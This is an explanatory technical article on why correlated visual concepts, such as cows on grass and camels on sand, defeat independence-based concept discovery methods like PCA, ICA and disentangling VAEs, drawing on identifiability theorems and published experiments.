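# Correlated visual concepts and why they defeat concept discovery based on independence

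## What are concept discovery and correlated concepts?

A concept is a recognisable property that can vary from picture to picture, such as the colour of an object or the ground it stands on. Concept discovery searches a trained image model for directions that represent concepts. Concepts are correlated when their values depend on each other across a collection of images. For example, cows mostly appear on grass and camels mostly on sand. Many discovery methods assume that concepts vary independently, but this is rarely true in collections of photographs.

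### Encoders, embeddings and directions

The first part of an image model, the encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called the embedding. Later layers use the embedding to name the object or, in a generative model, to redraw the picture. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning because it typically combines many properties that a person would keep apart, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*.

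Directions in the space of embeddings do better. The main evidence comes from linear probes. A single linear layer, trained with human labels on embeddings from the upper part of a network, performs very well on tasks such as object recognition. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) treat this as good support for the view that networks store concepts as directions. They caution that a direction can reliably detect sky or fur even when the network doesn't use it to make its prediction.

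It is easy to find a direction for a concept such as sand by labeling which images contain it and training a linear classifier on their embeddings. But labeling takes a lot of work, and a list of concepts written before examining a model can miss one it relies on. Unsupervised methods therefore look for directions first, and people name them afterward. In language models, researchers can often tie a direction to words. For images, according to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), human annotation remains the standard way to determine what a direction means.

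### A traffic light taken for a jack-o'-lantern

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) opens with a real error by ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which labelled a photograph of a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. To find out why, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues treated the neurons of the classifier's last layer as concepts and attached descriptive words to each.

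The strongest neuron on this photograph was described as "candles, burning, flame" and had an activation of 1.92. The classifier multiplies that activation by a weight for each class, 0.24 for jack-o'-lantern and 0.15 for traffic light, so the neuron added about 0.46 to the score for jack-o'-lantern, the wrong answer, and 0.29 to the score for traffic light, the right one. A neuron described as "stoplight, traffic light" added only another 0.29 to the traffic light score. Inspection showed that the "candles" neuron responded to very dark images. Most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds, and the model had learned to associate darkness with the class.

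Leemann and colleagues simplified this into three concepts for their opening figure, "darkness", "fire, red" and "pumpkins", and the diagnosis depends on keeping them separate. If a method returned one direction for both darkness and pumpkins, the explanation would show a large contribution from something pumpkin-like, and a user would conclude that the model had detected a pumpkin shape in the traffic light. The user would miss the actual fault, which is that the model tends to classify night scenes as jack-o'-lanterns. The original neuron was already misleading in this way, since the words used to describe it referred to flames but it responded to darkness.

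### The formal problem

Leemann and colleagues set the problem up as follows. An image has K concepts with values z = (z₁, …, z_K), for instance z₁ for the animal and z₂ for the ground. An unknown process g turns these values into an image, x = g(z), with far more pixels than there are concepts. The encoder f turns the image into an embedding, e = f(x). The embedding is then assumed to store the concepts linearly:

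e = f(g(z)) = Dz

Here D is an unknown K × K matrix of full rank, so every concept can be recovered from the embedding. A discovery method takes the encoder and a set of images and returns a K × K matrix M. The rows of M are the concept directions, and Me contains the recovered concept values.

The columns of D are easy to confuse with the rows of M, but they are different. Suppose e₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and e₂ = z₂. The encoder writes the animal along the direction (1, 0), but e₁ also includes some of the ground. The combination e₁ − 0.5e₂ gives the animal alone, so the correct row of M is (1, −0.5). Doumanoglou and colleagues use the reading direction (a row of M) to locate a concept in an image, and move along the writing direction (a column of D) to test whether the concept changes the model's prediction.

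A method identifies the concepts if it guarantees that

Me = PSz for every z,

where P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries, and S is an invertible diagonal matrix, which only rescales them. Each recovered number is then one true concept times a constant. Order and scale stay open because unlabelled images contain nothing to fix them: the ground may come out as concept 1 or concept 2, and darkness may come out as negative brightness. In the small example, an M with rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) passes. The identity matrix fails, because its first output is still z₁ + 0.5z₂.

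Leemann and colleagues call identifiability a minimal requirement. The set-up already makes the task easier, since the number of concepts is known, the storage is linear, and the theory supposes unlimited data. If a method cannot recover known concepts even here, there is little reason to trust it on a real network, where nobody can check the answer. A method that passes is guaranteed to work only under a theorem's assumptions about g, f and the distribution of z. Even e = Dz is a strong assumption. For a local explanation, it need only hold near the image under study, but Leemann and colleagues found that their trained encoders stored some concepts nonlinearly.

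The lack of a guarantee causes practical problems. Squires and Ravikumar point to findings on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed can give very different concepts. If a researcher then edits a concept to change the model's behaviour, the resulting change to the embedding depends on the seed.

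### Four ways for two concepts to occur together

The table below uses two animals and two kinds of ground as an example. Each row gives the shares of images that show the four combinations of animal and ground. The last column gives the linear correlation between animal and ground when each is coded as 0 or 1.

| Case | Cow, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, grass | Camel, sand | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
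| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlated, all cells filled | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| One cell empty | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Perfect co-occurrence | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

When the concepts are independent, knowing the ground gives no information about the animal. The two classical methods are principal component analysis (PCA), whose guarantees require uncorrelated concepts, and independent component analysis (ICA), whose guarantees require independent concepts.

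In the correlated case with all cells filled, 4 images in 100 break the pattern. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, use the same animals to argue that this case is the realistic one, since a cow on sand is unlikely but possible. They describe a distribution in which every combination can occur as having factorised support. The rare images matter because a couple of examples in which two concepts do not vary together are enough, in theory, to recover them separately, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) remark in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, a study of language models. A given method may not make use of so few examples.

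The row with the empty cell has no pictures of a cow on sand, yet its linear correlation is weaker than that of the row above it (0.58 against 0.92). Missing combinations are therefore a separate problem from strong correlation. The images still contain some evidence for telling the concepts apart, because camels appear on both kinds of ground.

Perfect co-occurrence removes that evidence. If z₁ = z₂ in every image, then e = z₁(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the columns of D. The embeddings lie on a single line, and any two vectors with the same sum would produce the same embeddings. Mueller and colleagues note that without further assumptions no model can separate completely correlated concepts, even with labels. Labels don't help because "cow" and "grass" would mark the same images.

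### Where the correlation comes from

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give two reasons why two concepts can be correlated. One concept may directly affect the other, or a hidden common cause may affect both. In their example of a common cause, foot length and body height in pictures of people both depend on age and sex.

The way people collect pictures is a third source of correlation. The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where a selection bias puts most cows in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) presents this as a causal diagram and describes a hypothetical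 second database, with cows photographed on farms in semi-arid African countries and camels in the Sahara, which changes the link between animal and background colour. A correlation of this sort can disappear in a new collection, which is less likely for the correlation between foot length and height.

Träuble and colleagues give three reasons to keep concepts separate even when they nearly always occur together. A model that merges them may fail on data where they are correlated differently. Such a model also doesn't let users vary one concept alone, for example to generate a short person with large feet. And when one of the concepts is a protected attribute such as sex, a decision based on the other will also reflect that attribute.

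### How researchers test the methods

Researchers need images with known true concepts to score a method, and most experiments on correlated concepts use three datasets of such images. The image counts come from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced the MPI3D dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 flat drawings of a heart, ellipse or square | shape, size, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position |
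| Shapes3D | 480,000 renderings of a solid object in a room | floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape, orientation |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 photographs of an object on a robot arm | object colour, shape, size, camera height, background colour, two joint angles |

MPI3D also exists in two simulated versions of the same size. The dataset contains all 1,036,800 combinations of its concepts: 6 colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 backgrounds and 40 positions for each of the two joints. The concepts are therefore independent by design, as in the other two datasets, and the experimenter has to introduce any correlation.

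Träuble and colleagues do this by resampling. They choose two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and draw training images with probability

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

and draw all other concepts uniformly. The constant α puts the two concepts on the same scale, so that the most likely combinations lie on the diagonal of the grid of values. (For this α must be the largest c₁ divided by the largest c₂, as Leemann and colleagues have it; Träuble and colleagues print the fraction the other way up.) The correlation width σ, measured relative to the range of values, sets how far images may stray from the diagonal. Träuble and colleagues used 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and infinity, which means no correlation.

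For concepts with many evenly spaced values, the formula gives a linear correlation of about 0.77 at σ = 0.2, 0.40 at 0.4 and 0.16 at 0.7. Roth and colleagues went as low as σ = 0.1, where the correlation is about 0.94, close to that of the filled cow-and-camel table. They also correlated two or three pairs at once, and in their hardest setting they correlated one concept with all the others. The formula gives every combination a nonzero probability, but at σ = 0.2 the far corner of the grid is about 270,000 times less likely than a point on the diagonal. Träuble and colleagues treat such corners as combinations the model has never seen.

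The usual measure of success is the DCI score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. What most papers report under that name is the disentanglement part, which Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) define in *DCI-ES*. A researcher trains a predictor to guess each true concept from the recovered dimensions and records how much each dimension contributes. The common implementation, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes, fits gradient-boosted decision trees on 10,000 images and tests them on 5,000. For recovered dimension i, let P_ij be the share of its total importance that goes to concept j. Its score is

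D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

that is, one minus the entropy of those shares. The overall score is the average of the D_i, weighted by how much each dimension matters. A dimension useful for one concept only scores 1, and a dimension equally useful for all of them scores 0. With two concepts, a split of 90 to 10 already brings the score down to 0.53.

Eastwood and colleagues connect the score to identifiability. With a linear predictor, as many dimensions as concepts, and all variables on the same scale, the method has recovered the concepts up to order and sign if disentanglement, completeness (each concept needs only one dimension) and informativeness (the prediction is perfect) all equal 1. Disentanglement measures only separation, so an even linear mixture of all concepts scores 0 although a linear predictor can recover every concept from it perfectly.

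A method can score well on average even when it fails to separate some concepts. Suppose it recovers four of the six Shapes3D concepts perfectly and mixes the other two half and half. The mixed dimensions still score 0.61 each because they are useless for the other four concepts, and the overall score is 0.87. If the score were computed on the mixed pair alone, it would be 0. Consistent with this, Träuble and colleagues found that scores over all concepts showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. Among the measures they tried, only DCI restricted to the correlated pair clearly revealed the mixing.

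The choice of test images also matters. In the filled cow-and-camel table, a direction that responds only to the ground predicts the animal correctly for 96% of images, so testing on such data can hardly distinguish it from a direction that responds to the animal. Its accuracy drops to 50% on images with independent concepts. Leemann and colleagues therefore train the models and run the discovery methods on correlated images but compute the scores on the full, uncorrelated dataset. Roth and colleagues also test on uncorrelated data. This is possible only because these datasets contain every combination of concept values. For photographs of birds, Leemann and colleagues had no true concept values, so they could only check how well the directions matched attributes that people had annotated.

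## Why do PCA and ICA fail when concepts are correlated?

PCA looks for directions whose scores are linearly uncorrelated, and ICA looks for directions whose scores are independent. This can work well if the true concepts have the same property. If they don't, both methods find directions that differ from the concepts, even with unlimited data.

### What the two methods guarantee

Leemann and colleagues restated the classical theorems for the setting where an embedding e stores the concepts z as e = Dz. Their PCA theorem requires the concepts to be uncorrelated, with non-zero and unequal variances. It also requires D to be orthonormal, which means that the encoder represents the concepts along perpendicular directions of length 1. Any orthonormal M that produces uncorrelated scores then satisfies Me = PSz, where P is a permutation matrix and S is a diagonal matrix with entries of 1 or −1,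 so PCA recovers the concepts up to order and sign.

Under these conditions, the covariance matrix of the embedding is DΛDᵀ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the concepts' variances. PCA computes the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the columns of D. The variances have to differ because eigenvectors are unique only when their eigenvalues differ. If two concepts have the same variance, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally valid eigenvectors. Leemann and colleagues think that concepts are unlikely to be stored in perpendicular directions in practice, so PCA is a doubtful choice even for uncorrelated concepts.

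The ICA theorem allows any D of full rank, but it requires the concepts to be independent and at most one of them to be Gaussian. Any M that makes the scores mutually independent then satisfies Me = PSz. Pierre Comon published this result in 1994, though *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces its proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

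Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, a standard Gaussian variable and its square have zero linear correlation, even though the first completely determines the second (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025, *Beyond independent component analysis*).

### Whitening and rotation

Most ICA algorithms begin with whitening, which transforms the embeddings so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If the covariance matrix of e has the eigendecomposition QΛQᵀ, one way to whiten is

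e_w = QΛ^(−1/2)Qᵀ(e − mean of e)

Read from right to left, this formula centres the data, rotates them onto their principal axes, rescales each axis to variance 1 and rotates them back. The rotation onto the principal axes is PCA, as *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) points out. Leaving out the last rotation, or adding a different one, also gives white data. The version above is called symmetric whitening.

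If the concepts z are independent and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the whitened embedding is e_w = Rz for some matrix R. Its covariance is RRᵀ, which whitening makes the identity, so R must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as "only half ICA" for this reason. With six concepts, the mixing matrix has 36 unknown entries. The covariance matrix supplies 21 distinct numbers, which leaves 15 rotation angles to find by other means.

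ICA finds them by looking for non-Gaussian scores. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions should be the single concepts. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, makes this exact for excess kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers that is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For independent concepts with unit variance and a direction w of length 1,

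kurt(wᵀz) = Σ_j w_j⁴ kurt(z_j)

With two uniform concepts, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along a direction aligned with one of them, but only −0.6 along the direction halfway between them. The search for the direction with the largest absolute excess kurtosis therefore ends at a single concept.

If the concepts are Gaussian, the formula gives 0 in every direction. A different measure wouldn't help, because independent Gaussian variables with unit variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. So z and any rotation of z produce the same distribution of embeddings. A single Gaussian concept is not a problem, because once the search has found all the others, only one perpendicular direction remains. The limit of one Gaussian concept matters in practice because popular generative image models often work with Gaussian embeddings, as Leemann and colleagues note.

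### Why the correct answer is out of reach

Rotating white data leaves them white, so ICA's scores are uncorrelated whichever rotation it chooses. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't change that. *Learning Bijective Feature Maps for Linear ICA* (2020) calls the matrices that ICA can produce in this way "decorrelating matrices".

The scores of a whitening-based method such as ICA always have zero covariance, so two correlated concepts can never both be among its outputs. If ICA did recover both, so that Me = PSz, the covariance between their scores would be s_i s_j Cov(z_i, z_j), where s_i and s_j are the non-zero scaling factors. This is not zero because the concepts are correlated.

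The argument applies to PCA and to the many ICA algorithms that whiten the data first, regardless of the amount of data, the quality of the optimiser or the shape of the distributions. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) lists JADE, EFICA and RADICAL among these algorithms. Skipping whitening doesn't help an algorithm that still aims for independent scores, because independent scores are also uncorrelated. These methods may still recover one concept of the pair correctly, as the second example below shows.

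### Example (a): two concepts with equal variance

In pictures of fruit, let z₁ be the shape, from round to long, and z₂ the colour, from red to yellow. Both concepts have mean 0 and variance 1. Long fruit tends to be yellow, and the linear correlation between z₁ and z₂ is 0.6. For simplicity, let the encoder store both concepts perfectly, so e = z. The correct M is then the identity matrix, and a discovery method only has to leave the embedding unchanged.

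The covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so PCA returns the sum and the difference of the concepts, each divided by √2, with variances 1.6 and 0.4. The first score separates long yellow fruit from round red fruit, and the second measures how far shape and colour depart from that pattern, so neither score isolates shape or colour.

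When the variances are equal, the directions don't depend on the strength of the correlation. A correlation of 0.01 would give the same sum and difference, with variances of 1.01 and 0.99. Unequal variances reduce the mixing but don't remove it. If shape had variance 4, colour had variance 1, and the correlation were still 0.6, the first PCA direction would weight colour 0.35 times as heavily as shape.

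Symmetric whitening gives scores that are much closer to the truth:

1.186z₁ − 0.395z₂ and 1.186z₂ − 0.395z₁

Each score contains its own concept minus one third of the other. If two fruits are equally yellow, the longer one therefore gets a lower "colour" score. A linear predictor would split each score's importance 75 to 25 between the two concepts, so the DCI score for this pair is only 0.19.

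No method with uncorrelated scores can do better than this on average. For two concepts with correlation ρ, every pair of uncorrelated scores with unit variance has the form RC^(−1/2)z, where C is the covariance matrix of the concepts and R is orthogonal. The correlations between the scores and their own concepts are the diagonal entries of RC^(1/2), and their sum is largest when R is the identity, which is symmetric whitening. The table shows this best case for several values of ρ, including those produced by three of the correlation widths σ used in test datasets.

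| Linear correlation of the concepts | Score's correlation with its own concept | Score's correlation with the other concept | Weight of the other concept relative to its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (σ = 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| 0.77 (σ = 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.43 | −0.47 |
| 0.94 (σ = 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.70 |

When concepts are moderately correlated, the damage in the best case is small enough that someone looking at example images might miss it. But ICA isn't guaranteed to reach the best case, because its rotation step selects for non-Gaussian scores, which can be further from the concepts.

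### Example (b): one concept partly determines the other

Suppose the same correlation of 0.6 arises as follows:

z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The embedding is an invertible linear mixture of s₁ and s₂, so Comon's theorem applies to them and guarantees that ICA recovers them. The first is the shape, exactly. The second is

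s₂ = (z₂ − 0.6z₁)/0.8

which is the colour with the part predictable from the shape removed. It measures how much yellower a fruit is than others of its shape usually are.

The value of s₂ is a poor measure of colour. A yellow apple with z = (−1, 1) has s₂ = 2, while an equally yellow banana with z = (1, 1) has s₂ = 0.5. A yellowish banana with z = (1, 0.6) and a reddish apple with z = (−1, −0.6) both have s₂ = 0.

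### Is the residual an error?

In causal discovery, researchers want to find s₂. The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) describes variables that influence each other through equations such as x₂ = bx₁ + e₂, where e₂ is an independent disturbance. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that ICA solves this model by recovering the disturbances, using a matrix that contains the effect b. Forré proves that the whole model is identifiable, including the direction of the effect, if the influences form no cycles and at most one disturbance is Gaussian.

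LiNGAM assumes that x₁ and x₂ are observed, but concept discovery starts with only the embedding. If B contains the effects of the concepts on each other, ICA recovers the product (I − B)D⁻¹, up to order and scale, and the embeddings alone don't determine how to split it into B and D. An encoder that mixes independent concepts can produce the same embeddings as an encoder that stores concepts separately when one concept influences the other. Without further information, a researcher therefore cannot recover the colour from the residual.

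The residual can make explanations of a classifier badly misleading. Suppose a classifier outputs only the colour, z₂. In terms of the ICA scores, this output is 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. The explanation would give shape a weight of 0.6, although changing the shape alone would not change the output.

The residual also depends on the collection of images, which a direction supposed to describe what the encoder stores should not do. If another collection of fruit images were generated in the same way but with a correlation of −0.6, ICA would return (z₂ + 0.6z₁)/0.8 from the same encoder.

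ICA fails in this example by the definition of identification, but it still gives a correct way to edit colour. Raising s₂ by 1 while holding s₁ fixed raises z₂ by 0.8 and leaves z₁ unchanged, so moving an embedding along the writing direction of s₂ changes only colour. However, the score s₂ is a poor measure of colour, so a researcher could not rely on it to detect colour. The score s₁ measures shape perfectly, but moving along its writing direction changes colour as well as shape.

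This defence also works only if one concept depends on the other as in the example. Suppose instead that a hidden common cause c affects both, as age affects foot length and height, so that z₁ = c + u₁ and z₂ = c + u₂. If c, u₁ and u₂ are independent and none of them is Gaussian, a theorem in Forré's notes implies that no two directions give independent scores. An ICA algorithm will still return the two directions that look least dependent by its own measure, but no identifiability theorem covers them. The effect in practice can be large. In one experiment with a trained image classifier, ICA's DCI score fell from 0.65 to 0.31 when Leemann and colleagues correlated two concepts with σ = 0.2.

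### With nonlinear mixing, independence is not enough

Everything so far relies on concepts being stored linearly. If instead x = g(z) for an unknown nonlinear function g, independence alone is not enough to identify the concepts z, even when they are truly independent.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this in 1999, building on a construction that Darmois had published decades earlier. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it for two variables x₁ and x₂. Replace x₂ by

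g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

In the fruit pictures, this would be a fruit's colour percentile among fruits of the same shape. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every shape, so the new variable is independent of shape. It is the nonlinear counterpart of the residual in example (b).

In the linear case, non-Gaussianity identified the right pair of scores, but in the nonlinear case nothing does. One could equally start from colour and compute the percentile of shape given colour, or start from a smooth mixture of the two, and each choice gives an independent pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, by independence alone, any observed variable could count as an independent component. Assumptions about the distributions don't help, because a further nonlinear function can give each variable whatever distribution is assumed.

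Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at methods that learn separate concepts from images. Take any two or more independent concepts whose distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

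1. Replace each concept by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian one.
3. Rotate the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. The variables remain independent and Gaussian.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

The rotation problem, which linear ICA has only with Gaussian concepts, therefore occurs for every distribution. Images generated from z by one process could have the same distribution as images generated from f(z) by another. A method that uses only the images cannot separate the concepts correctly for both processes.

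The theorem is about arbitrary generating processes. Locatello and colleagues proved it for independent concepts and expect a similar result for dependent ones. They point out that real images may have structure that a method could exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the right solution. The theorem rules out only a guarantee without assumptions about both the model and the data.

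Some of these assumptions restrict the function g, which can make independence less important. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023), for example, combines a sparsity condition on how the concepts influence the observed variables with a weaker requirement on the concepts' distribution. Some concepts may then depend on each other, and the independent ones remain identifiable.

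Assuming e = Dz avoids the nonlinear problem by also assuming that training has already undone g. But the impossibility result applies to that training too. A network that learns from unlabelled images alone is not guaranteed to store z rather than f(z), and a later linear analysis cannot correct this.

### ICA variants that allow some dependence

Several extensions of linear ICA relax the independence assumption, and each gives up something that matters for correlated concepts.

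Independent subspace analysis divides concepts into groups that must be independent of each other, while concepts within a group may depend on each other in any way. According to Forré, the method identifies the groups but leaves an arbitrary invertible transformation within each one undetermined. If shape and colour form a group, it can find the plane that contains both and separate that plane from, say, the background. This shows which concepts remain unseparated, but the method cannot find the individual directions for shape and colour within the plane.

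Topographic ICA lets concepts be strong at the same time. In the more general model that Ribot and colleagues study, each concept is a product z_i = σ_i ε_i, where the ε_i are independent with mean 0 and the positive scales σ_i may depend on each other. A large value of one concept, positive or negative, can then make a large value of another more likely, but it does not affect whether that value is positive or negative. The model can therefore represent unusual shapes occurring with unusual colours, but not long fruit tending to be yellow, because the linear correlation between concepts is still zero.

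*PMOG* (2010), a paper on separating mixed signals, goes further and allows linear correlation. It drops the requirement that the directions be perpendicular after whitening and looks for one non-Gaussian score at a time. Without that requirement, the search can find the same direction again, so it has to restart from random positions until it finds a new one. In example (b) with uniform s₁ and s₂, a search for the least Gaussian direction would still return the residual s₂ rather than the true colour z₂, because the residual's excess kurtosis is −1.2 and the true colour's is about −0.65.

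How far can one relax independence and keep a guarantee? Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, replaced it with restrictions on higher-order moments and proved identifiability for several models, including some in which the components share a common variance. Ribot and colleagues then found a limit for this kind of relaxation. The condition they call pairwise mean independence is

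E(z_i | z_j) = E(z_i) for every pair i ≠ j

Under pairwise mean independence, knowing one concept may change the spread of another, but not its average. This is enough to identify the concepts in general, though it is no longer sufficient for them to be non-Gaussian. For concepts with unit variance, it suffices that at most one has zero skewness, or that their kurtoses all differ. The extra condition is necessary because mean independence alone does not always distinguish the original concepts from a rotated version. For example, two independent uniform variables remain pairwise mean independent after a 45-degree rotation.

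A method that relies on cumulants of a single order (statistics such as skewness and kurtosis, and their multivariate counterparts) generally loses identifiability if pairwise mean independence fails for even one concept given one other. Pairwise mean independence still implies zero linear correlation. The fruit pictures violate it because long fruit is on average yellower than round fruit.

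## Do image models themselves merge correlated concepts?

In the fruit examples, the encoder stored shape and colour perfectly, and PCA and ICA mixed them afterwards. A trained encoder can also merge two concepts itself, in one of two ways. It can mix them by spreading both over the same coordinates while keeping all the information. In the equation e = Dz, D then still has full rank, and some matrix M recovers each concept. The encoder can also collapse them by keeping only a single number for the pair, in which case D loses rank and no M can recover both.

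Most of the evidence comes from Träuble and colleagues, who trained 4,260 variational autoencoders (VAEs) on images with induced correlations. A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latents that depart from a fixed distribution, the prior, which is usually a Gaussian in which the latents are independent. A VAE generates new images by decoding latents drawn from the prior.

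### Why an independent prior favours mixing

Suppose a VAE trained on pictures of people stores foot length in one latent and height in another. The model samples the two latents independently from the prior, so it generates tall people with tiny feet much more often than they occur in the data. This leaves less probability for the pictures that are common in the data.

Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues makes this precise. Let z be the true concepts, which depend on each other, and let u be the latents, which are independent under the prior. Assume that some smooth function f* with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of z into the prior. A model can then match the distribution of images perfectly if and only if its latents are entangled with the concepts. Latents are disentangled if each one depends on exactly one concept. The proof goes as follows:

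1. Describe the model by an invertible function f that turns concepts into latents, u = f(z). Assume that the decoder undoes f and then produces images exactly as the true process does. Any remaining error concerns only how often the model expects each combination of concepts.
2. Draw latents from the prior and apply the inverse of f. This gives the distribution of concepts that the model implies, p_f(z).
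3. The average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of images and the model's. If every image determines its concept values, this equals the divergence between the true p(z) and p_f(z), which is zero only if the two are the same.
4. If each latent depends on one concept, independent latents imply independent concepts under p_f(z). The true concepts are dependent, so the divergence is positive.
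5. Choosing f = f* makes the divergence zero. By step 4, f* must mix the concepts.

The proof also gives the size of the penalty. A disentangled model does best when it matches the distribution of each concept separately, and it then falls short by the mutual information between the concepts. For two Gaussian concepts with correlation ρ, this is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) per image. At σ = 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is about 0.16, 0.40 and 0.77, and the penalty is 0.01, 0.09 and 0.45. When the correlation is weak, mixing the concepts therefore improves the model's fit very little.

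The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to independent concepts, where infinitely many mixed latents fit the data as well as the correct ones. When concepts are correlated but the prior is independent, some mixed latents fit strictly better than the correct ones, so more data or a better optimiser will not favour the correct latents. A prior that allowed dependence could remove this disadvantage, but mixed latents would then presumably fit as well as the correct ones again.

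The proposition predicts that the optimal latents mix the two concepts. Because f* is invertible, the latents still contain both. One valid solution is the pair from the previous section, a fruit's shape and its colour percentile among fruits of that shape.

Training may reach a different solution, since VAEs maximise only a lower bound on the likelihood and the architecture may favour other solutions. The latents may not even be uncorrelated in practice. A VAE encoder outputs a mean for each latent and adds noise, and researchers usually take the means as the embedding. In experiments on data with independent concepts, Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the noisy latents less dependent but the means more dependent.

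### What the trained models did

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 of the models without supervision, using six VAE methods that encourage separate latents in different ways. β-VAE increases the weight of the prior penalty, and AnnealedVAE gradually lets the latents carry more information. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between latents directly, while DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise departures from a factorised distribution. They ran each method with six hyperparameter settings and five random seeds, giving 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength. Every model had ten latents.

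To measure mixing, they trained boosted trees to predict each concept from the latents and linked each concept to each latent with a weight equal to the latent's importance. They then deleted all links below a threshold, which they gradually raised. The pairwise entanglement score is the highest threshold at which two concepts are still connected through shared latents. The table gives the average score of the correlated pair in each of the five dataset variants, with the median of all other pairs for comparison. Azimuth is the orientation concept in Shapes3D.

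| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Shapes3D: object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: object colour, azimuth | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
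| MPI3D: the two joint angles | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

In Shapes3D the effect is large at σ = 0.2 and 0.4 and nearly gone at 0.7, as the size of the penalty would suggest. The effects in dSprites and MPI3D are much smaller, but they depend on the measure. When the links are based on mutual information instead of tree importance, the dSprites score rises from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2. The MPI3D score rises only from 0.49 to 0.54. Other pairs in MPI3D score about 0.25, so the models mixed the two joints even when the joints were independent, and correlation added little.

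Every method had this problem in Shapes3D. For object size and azimuth, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had very low scores without correlation (0.03 and 0.05) but the two highest scores at σ = 0.2 (0.48 and 0.41). This fits Proposition 1, since these two methods penalize dependence between latents most strongly, although the study did not isolate the effect of that penalty.

Träuble and colleagues examined the mixing by changing one latent at a time and decoding the result. At σ = 0.2 and 0.4, two latents typically encoded both correlated concepts. One followed the correlation line, changing size and azimuth together, and the other moved across the line, capturing deviations from the correlation. These are roughly the sum and difference that PCA returned for the fruit with equal variances.

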